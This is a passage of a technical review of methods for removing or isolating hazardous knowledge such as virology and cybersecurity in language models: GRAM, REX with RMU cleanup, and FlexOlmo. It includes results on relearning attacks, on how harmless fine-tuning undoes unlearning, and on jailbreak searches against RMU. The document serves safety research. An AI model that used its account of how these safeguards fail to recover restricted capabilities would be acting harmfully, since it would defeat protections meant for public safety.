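
GRAM also worked with more modules. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20, the general score stayed at about 0.88 and the score on kept topics at about 0.9. Scores on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising slightly as the same amount of restricted text was divided among more modules.

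### Four real subjects

The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text included papers that the team converted in the same way as the restricted ones, so that a model couldn't score well on virology just by learning how papers are laid out.

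The scores are averages over five profiles, one with no restricted subject and four with one each:

| Method | General text | Subject kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA branches | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Roland and colleagues describe the fully fine-tuned branches as performing similarly, without giving figures at this size.

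GRAM's specialists meet both parts of capability parity fairly well. With the right module turned on, they score within a few points of an ordinary unfiltered model on general text and on their own subject. SGTM's looser version reached only 0.70 on biology, though that figure came from comparing models of different sizes.

GRAM's large lead over filtering on the kept subject is probably an artefact of how the training batches were put together. Each weight update added up gradients from several small batches, which covered a mixture of subjects for the ordinary baseline but were all of the same kind for the other models at this size. At 200 million parameters, an unfiltered model trained on same-kind batches scored only 0.76 on the restricted subjects, so the batching alone could explain the filtered specialists' 0.82. GRAM compensated by sampling restricted text three or four times as often.

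The removal score of 0.54 is also an average of very different results. When only the virology module was on, Roland and colleagues' model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. They don't give a separate figure for removed virology. If each subject's score is the same whichever other module is on, it works out at

4 × 0.543 − (0.07 + 0.65 + 0.76) ≈ 0.69.

With its virology module off, then, the model predicts virology papers about as well as an ordinary model 69% of the way through training.

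In a few sample sentences, Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module made the model worse mainly at specialist words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and hardly affected other words. The score is also high because they labelled whole datasets, so web pages about viruses or computer security would have counted as general text. GRAM imitates a filter, and here the filter left much of each subject in the general text. A developer would have to label those pages too.

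### A weak attack

To test tamper-resistance, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. They repeated this text up to 200 times, stopping when the model no longer improved on unseen text. Fine-tuning closed the following share of the gap between each model and the unfiltered baseline:

| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| LoRA branches | 9% |
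| Filtering | 10% |
| GRAM | 19% |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 83% |

GRAM was far more resistant than unlearning, but it regained about twice as much as filtering did. One would expect this if the shared parameters had learned a little from the restricted papers.

Half a million tokens is 1.3% of the text each subject had in training. Roland and colleagues chose it to represent a limited attacker, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly with more data or compute. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a public repository, so an attacker could download as many as the developer used. In the SGTM experiment, fully restoring biology took 92 million tokens. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for GRAM, so a developer that publishes the weights doesn't know how much protection GRAM provides.

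### What it costs

Filtering needs five pretraining runs for five profiles. GRAM needs one, which is the fivefold saving that Roland and colleagues report. But both kinds of branch have the same advantage:

| Method | Training compute, in ordinary runs | What the developer serves |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | Five networks |
| Fully fine-tuned branches | 1 | Five networks |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 1 | Five networks |
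| LoRA branches | 1 | One network and four adapters |
| GRAM | 1 | One network and four modules |

The team shortened GRAM's training slightly to offset the modules' extra arithmetic. Any further inefficiency shows up as lost ability. A general score of 0.96 is equivalent to wasting 4% of the compute, or $20 million of a $500 million run, although the margin of error is as large as the loss.

Branching also took little compute here. Each LoRA adapter trained on roughly equal amounts of restricted and general text, about 80 million tokens for virology. This was 0.5% of the length of pretraining, close to the 0.4% that restored the largest protein model. When restricted subjects make up so little of the corpus, saving training compute is little reason to prefer modules to branches.

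GRAM differs from full branches more clearly in serving costs. Each module has 49 million parameters, so all four add about a quarter to the size of the model, and serving a user cleared for one subject takes about 6% more parameters than serving the public. A developer should be able to serve everyone from the same hardware, running the virology module only for virologists, so that no separate rack sits idle between specialists' requests. LoRA adapters can share a base model in the same way.

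Keeping all the modules in one network is a security risk, because a thief who copied it would get its knowledge of every subject, as with Claude Mythos. Deleting the modules from most servers would reduce this risk, but the developer would again need separate hardware for specialists. A developer of open-weight models can delete the modules before publication. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned this research as one method that might make open-weight models safer.

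### How GRAM compares with LoRA

When every document was labelled, LoRA branches did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. They performed slightly better on the kept subject and removed the others slightly more thoroughly. LoRA branches also require no change to pretraining, and the base model never trains on restricted text.

In an earlier abstract for ICML, when they had tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues said that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the July version, LoRA is a strong competitor when used with a mix of general and restricted text that the team optimised. The comparison evidently depends a good deal on how carefully researchers tune each method.

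Roland and colleagues also swapped the module types at 100 million parameters, training LoRA adapters by GRAM's rules and small MLPs as branches. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the type of module. GRAM's distinguishing feature is therefore that it trains on the restricted text throughout pretraining, while the shared parameters are still learning. Early exposure gave models an advantage in DatologyAI's fine-tuning experiments, but here learning a subject late in an adapter worked just as well.

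The experiment may have favoured LoRA, because each subject had little text and the models went through it only a few times. Roland and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that adapters would fall behind with longer training on more material because their capacity is limited.

### Turning on several modules

A biosecurity laboratory may need both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM trains with at most one module on at a time when all the text has labels, so it wasn't obvious that several would work together. Roland and colleagues compared a model that had only virology on with one that had all four subjects on:

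| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM's modules combined well, but adding four LoRA adapters together badly hurt the model's performance. With all four adapters on, the model was barely better at cybersecurity than with the cybersecurity adapter off. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for why GRAM's modules combined better.

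The combination still lowered GRAM's general score by six points, a loss that a vetted user would probably notice if it were as large in a frontier model. The paper reports no results for combinations of two or three, so most of the 16 profiles are untested.

This advantage matters most to a developer that wants to match each user's access closely to their needs. A developer that gives all vetted users the same specialist model could train one LoRA adapter on all the restricted subjects, without having to add separate adapters together.

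The developer can also turn a module partly on. When Roland and colleagues set m to values between 0 and 1, the model's ability in that module's subject rose steadily with m and its general ability stayed the same. In principle this allows partial access, but a setting of 0.5 would make the model less accurate across all of virology rather than restrict it to the safer half.

### When half of the labels are missing

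GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general, so the shared parameters learned from half of the restricted papers. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and updated the whole network. They used models with 400 million parameters and cut the width of GRAM's modules from 10% of the ordinary MLP's width to 1.25%.

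| Half of the text labelled | General text | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Filtering out half of the restricted text removed little of the restricted knowledge, because the model learned most of the same things from the other half. GRAM removed far more, presumably through absorption.

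The advantage shrank from 25 points to 9 after the short relearning test. Some of the missing knowledge was apparently still in the shared parameters, where a little fine-tuning could recover it. For an open-weight model, 9 points against a weak attacker is a modest gain.

Roland and colleagues tested only the public configuration in this experiment, with every module off, so the results don't show how good the specialists were. Much smaller modules, trained partly on text about all subjects, might have produced worse specialists. The missing labels were random, unlike a real classifier's errors, as they were in SGTM's test on Spanish.

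### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, increasing the amount of text along with the number of parameters. They kept the virology module on and measured how much the models knew about the other three subjects. These are their figures for three of the sizes:

| Parameters | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM | After relearning, filtering | After relearning, GRAM |
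|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to filtering's at every model size. Removing a subject also worked better in larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model spends most of its training learning how language works in general, which it can do without virology or Lisp. A larger model gets past that stage and learns more from each subject, so it loses more when the subject is missing. These scores are relative, though, and in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

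Much of the apparent rise in tamper-resistance with model size comes from the test, which used half a million tokens for the attack at every size. That was about 22% of each subject's text at 50 million parameters, but only 0.2% at 5 billion. An attacker who wanted a larger model's knowledge would presumably use more data.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored an unusually high 1.51 on virology, as though the unfiltered baseline had trained for about 1.5 times as long. Filtering scored 1.01 and LoRA 1.05. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's high score to how they built their batches. At smaller sizes, they had oversampled restricted text to make up for batches that each contained only one kind of text. At 5 billion, they switched to mixed batches but kept the oversampling. A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Changing to mixed batches raised GRAM's score on kept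 subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, even without oversampling, and left its removal score almost unchanged. They think the correct score at 5 billion would be close to those of the other methods.

The mistake may be useful, because a developer can apparently train a module on its subject more often than it occurs in the corpus and get a specialist that contains more knowledge of that subject than an ordinary unfiltered model. At 5 billion parameters, removing the other subjects still worked at least as well as filtering them out. This result comes from a single run, though, and oversampling would probably help a separately trained specialist too.

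Even the largest model was tiny by current standards. It trained on 99 billion tokens, which takes

6 × (5 × 10^9) × (99 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations.

That is about an eighth of the compute for one *Deep Ignorance* model and roughly 1/170,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### What a developer would still need to know

All of GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues say that these scores usually track performance on real tasks but may miss something important. A model that predicts virology papers at 97% of the baseline's level might not do as well at working out why an experiment failed. It is also unclear what a removal score of 0.69 means for an attacker, because the model could retain only harmless background knowledge or most of the steps of a dangerous procedure.

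A more practical gap is that none of the models went through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether such post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Training on virology problems with the virology module on could move some of the knowledge into the shared parameters, but if the developer kept the module off, the specialist might never learn to use the module's knowledge. Post-training each profile separately would avoid this conflict, but the profiles would no longer share one set of weights, and the developer would lose the savings in serving.

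*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows that gradient routing can at least be applied at this stage. It routes updates into adapters on a frozen pretrained model, with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. But it deals with confining unwanted behaviour, which is a different problem from confining knowledge of a scientific field.

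Some subjects may not separate at all. With the module for each subject turned off, the GRAM model scored 0.07 on Lisp but 0.76 on cybersecurity, although it had trained on about the same amount of text in each. Lisp's syntax appears almost nowhere else, whereas cybersecurity papers draw on networking, operating systems and ordinary programming, all of which a public model needs. Roland and colleagues note that if dangerous skill in a subject consists mostly of such general abilities, filtering fails too, because removing the danger means removing too much else.

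Like a filtered model, a GRAM model can still use hazardous text that a user supplies. A reply under Roland and colleagues' post about the paper points out that having the model read millions of tokens of virology would at least take extra compute.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues warn that building it into a frontier company's training system would take significant effort and add complexity the company might prefer to avoid. The developer also has to choose its restricted subjects before pretraining begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* notes that GRAM can't be added to a model that has already learned those subjects.

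## REX: moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM control where knowledge goes as a model first learns it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Cheng Jin, Zhongtian Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed REX, short for "relocating into removable experts", a method for models that have already learned a restricted subject. The developer adds new parameters to a finished model, moves as much of the hazardous knowledge as possible into them, and deletes them from the public version. REX doesn't require a new pretraining run, but the model has to be a mixture of experts.

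### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

The sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts layer, called experts, are small MLPs. The router that chooses among them is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by x, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, gives each expert a score. The K experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

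output = g₁ × expert₁(x) + g₂ × expert₂(x) + ... + g_K × expert_K(x).

The weights g are larger for experts with higher scores, and they add up to 1. The other experts do nothing for that token.

One of the three models the REX team used, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 40 of these layers. In each layer, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. KerasHub's developer page *qwen3 5 moe 35b a3b* lists about 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any one token.

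A developer can copy or delete an expert without touching the others. But training doesn't assign subjects to experts, so there is no virology expert to delete. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) warns that the knowledge a developer wants to remove may be spread over several experts. According to *GRIP* (2026), unlearning can also change the router so that questions no longer reach the experts with the relevant knowledge, even though that knowledge stays in their weights. REX deliberately redirects hazardous text towards experts that the developer will delete.

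### Copying experts and dividing the text

The REX team worked on biology and cybersecurity separately. For hazardous text, it used the collections that Li and colleagues had assembled for unlearning experiments with WMDP. The biology collection consists of papers that Li and colleagues had used to write WMDP's biology questions, so it matches those questions unusually well. For general text, the team used educational web pages.

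To find the experts to copy, the team counted how often the router picked each one for hazardous text and for general text, and subtracted the second frequency from the first. Suppose the router picks expert A for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, and expert B for 15% and 3%. Expert B is the better one to copy because it is more specific to the hazardous subject, even though the router picks A more often. In every layer, the team copied the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router.

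It then scaled down the eight originals by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model and subject. At full strength, they would have competed with their copies for hazardous text. Setting them to zero would have severely damaged general ability, because the model also uses them heavily for ordinary text.

The next stage is further training on both kinds of text, under these rules:

| Training text | Experts the router can pick | Experts that learn |
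|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Only the copies |
| General | Only the originals | Only the originals |

The router learns from both kinds of text, while the attention heads, the embeddings and the shared expert stay frozen. Because general text never passes through the copies, the originals have to process it without them. The originals also stop learning from hazardous text, so the hazardous knowledge they hold should fade. Such forgetting is usually an unwanted side effect of further training, but REX relies on it to remove much of the hazardous knowledge from the originals.

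In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology on Qwen3.5, REX set the copies' learning rate to zero, so the copies kept what they had inherited while the originals and the router changed. "Relocation" in these cases means that the knowledge survives in the copies and weakens in the originals.

Two extra losses, or training penalties, steer the router. The mass loss penalizes it when the copies' average share of the weights g is below a floor of 65% or 75% on hazardous text, or above 2% on general text. But a copy with a tiny weight can still take one of the eight places, so on general text the rank loss pushes the highest-scoring copy below the eighth-best original by a set margin. The router has to learn this because, after training, nothing else keeps general text away from the copies in the specialist model.

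After this stage, the copies' share on hazardous biology had risen from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, where the team had far less text, it rose only from 15–22% to 35–47%. Experts that would remain in the public model therefore still processed much of the hazardous text.

### Deleting the copies and cleaning up with RMU

Deleting the copies lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's biology questions from its original 83.2% to 62.9%. Intern-S2's score fell from 83.4% to 64.3%, and that of Gemma 4, Google's open model, fell from 78.9% to 70.2%. Since guessing scores 25%, all three public models still contained a lot of knowledge of the subject.

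The team checked that the drop didn't come simply from making the network smaller. In Intern-S2, it deleted eight randomly chosen original experts per layer instead of the copies, and repeated this with five random selections. The biology score averaged 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% before any deletion. Both kinds of deletion left MMLU, the general-knowledge test, at about 82%. The eight copies evidently matter much more to hazardous biology than eight random experts.

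On Intern-S2, the special routing rules removed only four points more than SGTM's masking rule did alone.

To remove more of what remains, the team uses RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning. It works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In slightly simplified notation, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss as

loss = ‖h(hazardous) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(general) − h₀(general)‖².

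Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the hidden state of a frozen copy from before RMU. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets how far training pushes hidden states in that direction. The first term pulls the hidden states of all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive no usable information. The second term keeps the hidden states of general text where they were, and α sets the weight of this term.

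An early version of RMU by Li and colleagues used a more meaningful direction, the difference between the model's hidden states when told that it was a novice and when told that it was an expert. The unlearning was hard to defeat with prompts. An automated search for jailbreaks got a correct answer from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. This doesn't show that the unlearning would survive changes to the weights, because RMU can stop the model from reaching a fact without erasing it.

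In REX, the cleanup adjusts expert MLPs in just three early layers. On Qwen3.5, it lowered the public model's biology score from 62.9% to 32.4%, a bigger drop than deleting the copies had caused. The same cleanup without any relocation or deletion lowered the score to 41.6%. Before any fine-tuning, then, relocating knowledge into copied experts and deleting them brought the score about nine points lower than RMU alone.

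Putting the copies back into the cleaned model creates the specialist and returns Qwen3.5's score to 80.8%. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* concludes from the 48-point difference that the knowledge is stored in the copies. That seems too strong, because the same model scored 62.9% without the copies before RMU changed three of its 40 layers. The other layers probably still hold much of the knowledge, and putting the copies back may restore access to it by letting hazardous text bypass the scrambled experts.

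### Post-training both models at once

REX has a procedure for post-training, whereas GRAM's developers never tested their method with it. The developer fine-tunes the specialist with the copies in place, then deletes them again to make the public model, so one round of training updates both models. The REX team updated every parameter, using 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

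These are the results for biology on Qwen3.5:

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Specialist, before fine-tuning | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Public, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Original, after the same fine-tuning | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Specialist, after fine-tuning | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| Public, after fine-tuning | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The public model regained about ten points on WMDP. Some of its final 42.8% score may not reflect knowledge, because a model can do well on these questions by picking the longest answer.

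The other WMDP scores after fine-tuning were:

| Model and subject | Original | Specialist | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, biology | 84.5% | 78.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.8% | 76.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3% | 50.3% | 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1% | 55.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1% | 45.1% | 34.0% |

Biology on Intern-S2 is the weakest case. Fine-tuning raised the public model's score by 25 points from 29.6%, restoring about half of the original model's advantage over guessing. The team doesn't explain why. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* describes the model as Qwen3.5 with further pretraining on scientific material, which may have spread biology more widely through the network. The router also separated the two kinds of text less cleanly than in the other models, giving the copies 20% of the weight on general text. If the scientific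 training is the reason, REX may work worst on the models biologists most want to use.

### Nine unlearning methods for comparison

The team compared REX with nine methods that change a finished model's existing weights. Only four of them left the model usable in all six settings, meaning it kept at least half of its original score on each of four general tests. Two methods ruined the model in every setting. One of these was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make hazardous text less likely.

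Before fine-tuning, REX had no clear lead. It removed the most in three of the six settings, and elsewhere it was within five points of the best usable method. But after all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning, REX's public model had the lowest WMDP score in every setting. Its lead over the next best was 20 to 33 points in biology and 1.5 to 13 points in cybersecurity. The contrast with RMU, as the team applied it to the original models, is typical:

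| Biology | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning on data with no life science undid nearly all of RMU's effect, so RMU must have left the virology knowledge in the weights. The data can hardly have taught the models virology, and better test-taking doesn't explain the recovery either, because the same fine-tuning raised the original models' scores by only about a point.

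*BLUR* (2025) also describes models that regained biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general datasets. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's knowledge of business. It attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure, because training on text structured like the removed material changes the weights in similar directions.

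### What the specialist keeps and the public loses

After fine-tuning, the REX specialists scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models given the same training. The gap is small for biology on Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. It means more in cybersecurity, where the original models weren't far above guessing to begin with. On Gemma 4, the specialist's six-point deficit is almost a quarter of the original model's advantage over guessing:

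6.0 / (51.1 − 25) ≈ 0.23.

The specialists nearly matched the fine-tuned originals in general ability. The biology specialists scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower on MMLU, and on Qwen3.5 the specialist matched the original in school mathematics and following instructions. However, the fine-tuning data contained no life science, so the biology specialists got no practice in using the restricted knowledge. A developer would want to train a specialist on virology problems, but the team didn't test whether this would put virology back into the public model.

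There is reason to expect some leakage during post-training, because the masks that separate the two kinds of text apply only during relocation. In post-training, the developer relies on the router to send virology to the copies, but the attention heads, the shared expert and any other experts in use also learn from it. The team used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning might affect the separation differently.

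The public model loses a lot of ordinary biology knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the biology version of Qwen3.5 scored five points below the original on MMLU. The ten subjects in biology and health make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% of the loss. The model's average in those subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, and fine-tuning brought it back only to 72.8%. In all other subjects, it averaged 79.7% after fine-tuning, two points below the original.

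Performance on the neighbouring subjects fell similarly in the other two models, and the cybersecurity versions got worse at computer science. RMU did less of this damage. On Intern-S2, the cleanup alone left the biology and health subjects at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for REX, but fine-tuning could then uncover much more hazardous knowledge.

Mathematics also suffered in one case, where removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning reversed almost all of the drop, so the ability was probably disrupted rather than lost.

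### Fine-tuning without the copies

REX's low scores after fine-tuning depend on the copies being there during the training. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. The team ran an experiment close to this situation, deleting the copies, cleaning up with RMU, and then fine-tuning the public model directly on the same 250 million tokens:

| WMDP biology after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
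|---|---|---|---|
| The same RMU cleanup alone | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the copies, which the team then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The team's explanation for the last two rows is that the router sends subject-related tokens to the copies, so what the model learns from those tokens disappears when the developer deletes the copies. This can't fully explain the biology result, since the data contained so little biology. Training may also have less to repair while the copies are in place, because the model can already handle whatever biology turns up in general text. Without them, RMU's damage causes errors, and training reduces those errors by restoring access to the old knowledge. SGTM's developers suggest a similar explanation for why reserved parameters absorb unlabelled text.

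Whichever explanation is right, the 63.0% matters more than the 42.8% to a developer of an open-weight model. It almost exactly matches Qwen3.5's score after deletion but before RMU, so the fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU but not the deletion. As with circuit breaking, a company could undo RMU by accident. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't have this weakness, because they had no old knowledge for harmless training to uncover.

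A deliberate attacker would train on virology papers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* includes no such test, so we don't know how many tokens of biology text it would take to undo REX. Undoing SGTM took 92 million, and REX would probably take far fewer, given how much knowledge came back without any biology text.

A developer with closed weights is in a better position because it does all the training itself. It can keep the copies in place each time it trains the model, as long as it doesn't let customers freely fine-tune the public version.

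### Compute, serving and a second subject

The REX team doesn't report how many GPU-hours its method took, but its token counts allow a rough estimate. Relocating biology in Qwen3.5 used 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text. With 3 billion active parameters, that comes to

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (273 × 10^6) ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 operations.

Even if an H100 ran at 5% of its peak speed, this would take about 28 GPU-hours, or $65 at $2.35 an hour. The cleanup adds a pass through the hazardous text, and the developer would have to pay for the post-training anyway. Finding good settings probably costs more than using them, because the scaling factors, learning rates and RMU settings varied between models and subjects. But that cost is negligible compared with the cost of a pretraining run.

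Serving the specialist also takes few additional resources. Adding eight experts per layer increases Qwen3.5's expert count by about 3%, and the router still picks eight for each token. In two of the cybersecurity settings, the team compared deleting the copies with blocking the router from picking them, and the scores differed by less than half a point. A developer that keeps its weights private could therefore run one network for everybody and let the router use the copies only for vetted users. As with GRAM, anyone who stole that network would get the hazardous knowledge too.

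Later in October, the same laboratory applied REX to its own model. In *Safin-1.5*, Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved biology and cybersecurity knowledge into one set of 16 copied experts per layer, using only about 67 million tokens. After fine-tuning, the specialist scored 82.8% on biology and 57.4% on cybersecurity, compared with 82.6% and 58.3% for the original model before fine-tuning. The public version scored 40.8% and 32.5%. When the team fine-tuned the public version without the copies, its biology score again rose much further, to 64.0%.

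Zheng and colleagues then trained the specialist further to resist jailbreaks and deleted the copies again. The resulting public model scored 43.7% on biology and 33.2% on cybersecurity, so the second update had restored little knowledge of either subject. A developer could keep the specialist current this way, since each upgrade also produces a new public model.

A single set of copies allows only two versions of the model, one with knowledge of both subjects and one with knowledge of neither. Separate sets would give the developer more control, but neither study put two sets in the same model, where each would have to work whether the other was on or off.

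## FlexOlmo: experts trained separately on restricted data

GRAM and REX both require the developer to hold the hazardous text and train on it. FlexOlmo, a design the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in July 2025, allows another organisation, the data owner, to do both instead. After the developer finishes a public model, the data owner trains an extra expert for it on documents that never leave the owner's computers.

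### One expert per subject

FlexOlmo's design builds on *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the MLP in every layer with eight experts, each for one kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a document's label determined which expert processed it. The experts shared the attention heads and embeddings.

They tested removal by switching off one expert at a time in their smallest model and comparing the result with a model trained without that expert's kind of text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so higher perplexity means worse predictions.

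| Text | Expert on | Expert off | Model never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Switching off the medical expert produced about two thirds of the effect of never training on medical papers. The shared attention heads and embeddings had also been trained on those papers and presumably retained some of their content. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that all information about its subject is gone from the model.

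They also added experts to a finished model by copying the expert closest to the new subject and training only the copy. This left the rest of the model unchanged.

DEMix works badly when one subject has little text. Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every subject had enough, but hazardous subjects are a tiny part of a corpus. DEMix has no core MLP that runs on all text, so each expert has to learn ordinary language from its own documents. Roland and colleagues tried it on their dataset of children's stories, where each restricted topic made up about 2% of the text. DEMix scored 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.25 on general stories, while GRAM scored 0.95 and 0.94.

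### Training around a frozen public model

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a finished public model as the common core. That model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text, which took three days on 512 H100s.

Each data owner copies the MLP in every layer of this model and adds a small router that weighs the two experts, the original MLP and its copy. The owner freezes everything from the public model, including the original MLPs and the attention heads, and trains only the copies and their row of the router on the private documents. Shi and colleagues call this row a router embedding. It starts as an average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of the owner's documents.

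The frozen model serves as an anchor. Owners who never communicate each train an expert to work alongside the same public expert, so their experts should also work alongside each other. In an ablation without this coordinated training, the average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

To merge the experts, the developer puts them side by side in each layer and stacks their rows into one router matrix. No one has to train on the combined data. Each private expert also gets a negative bias b, and the model prefers expert i to the public one for a token x only when

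rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x,

where the r's are the rows of the router. The bias makes up for the fact that each expert has competed only with the public one during training and now has to compete with all the others. The owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer can use those to tune the router.

The developer can leave an expert out by deleting it and its row. The private documents never updated anything else, so the shared layers contain no trace of them. This guarantee is stronger than DEMix's, and stronger than GRAM's in its main experiment, where restricted text also updated the shared parameters.

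### What the experts added

Shi and colleagues simulated seven closed datasets: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the public model. The merged model had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active for each token.

| Test | Public model | That subject's expert alone | Merged model |
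|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.9 | – | 60.4 |
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | – | 52.4 |

The average rose by 24%, although the paper's abstract gives 41%. The experts were poor models on their own. The code expert, for example, scored only 29.5 on MMLU, so the merged model depends on the public expert for much of its general ability.

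In a smaller test with three closed datasets, Shi and colleagues compared separate training with joint training on everything:

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

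FlexOlmo achieved three quarters of the improvement that the larger joint run did:

(47.8 − 36.9) / (51.5 − 36.9) ≈ 0.75.

By the same calculation, it achieved 94% of the improvement in mathematics but only 63% in code. Both joint models started from the finished public model, so they also learned the closed subjects late. The comparison therefore measures the loss from training experts separately, but not the loss from leaving a subject out of pretraining.

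When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the merged model, it got worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks.

### Whether an expert gives away its data

A data owner who shares an expert might worry that someone could recover its training documents. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

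| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the dataset | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the dataset | 1.6% |
| Model deliberately overfitted to a small dataset | 60% |

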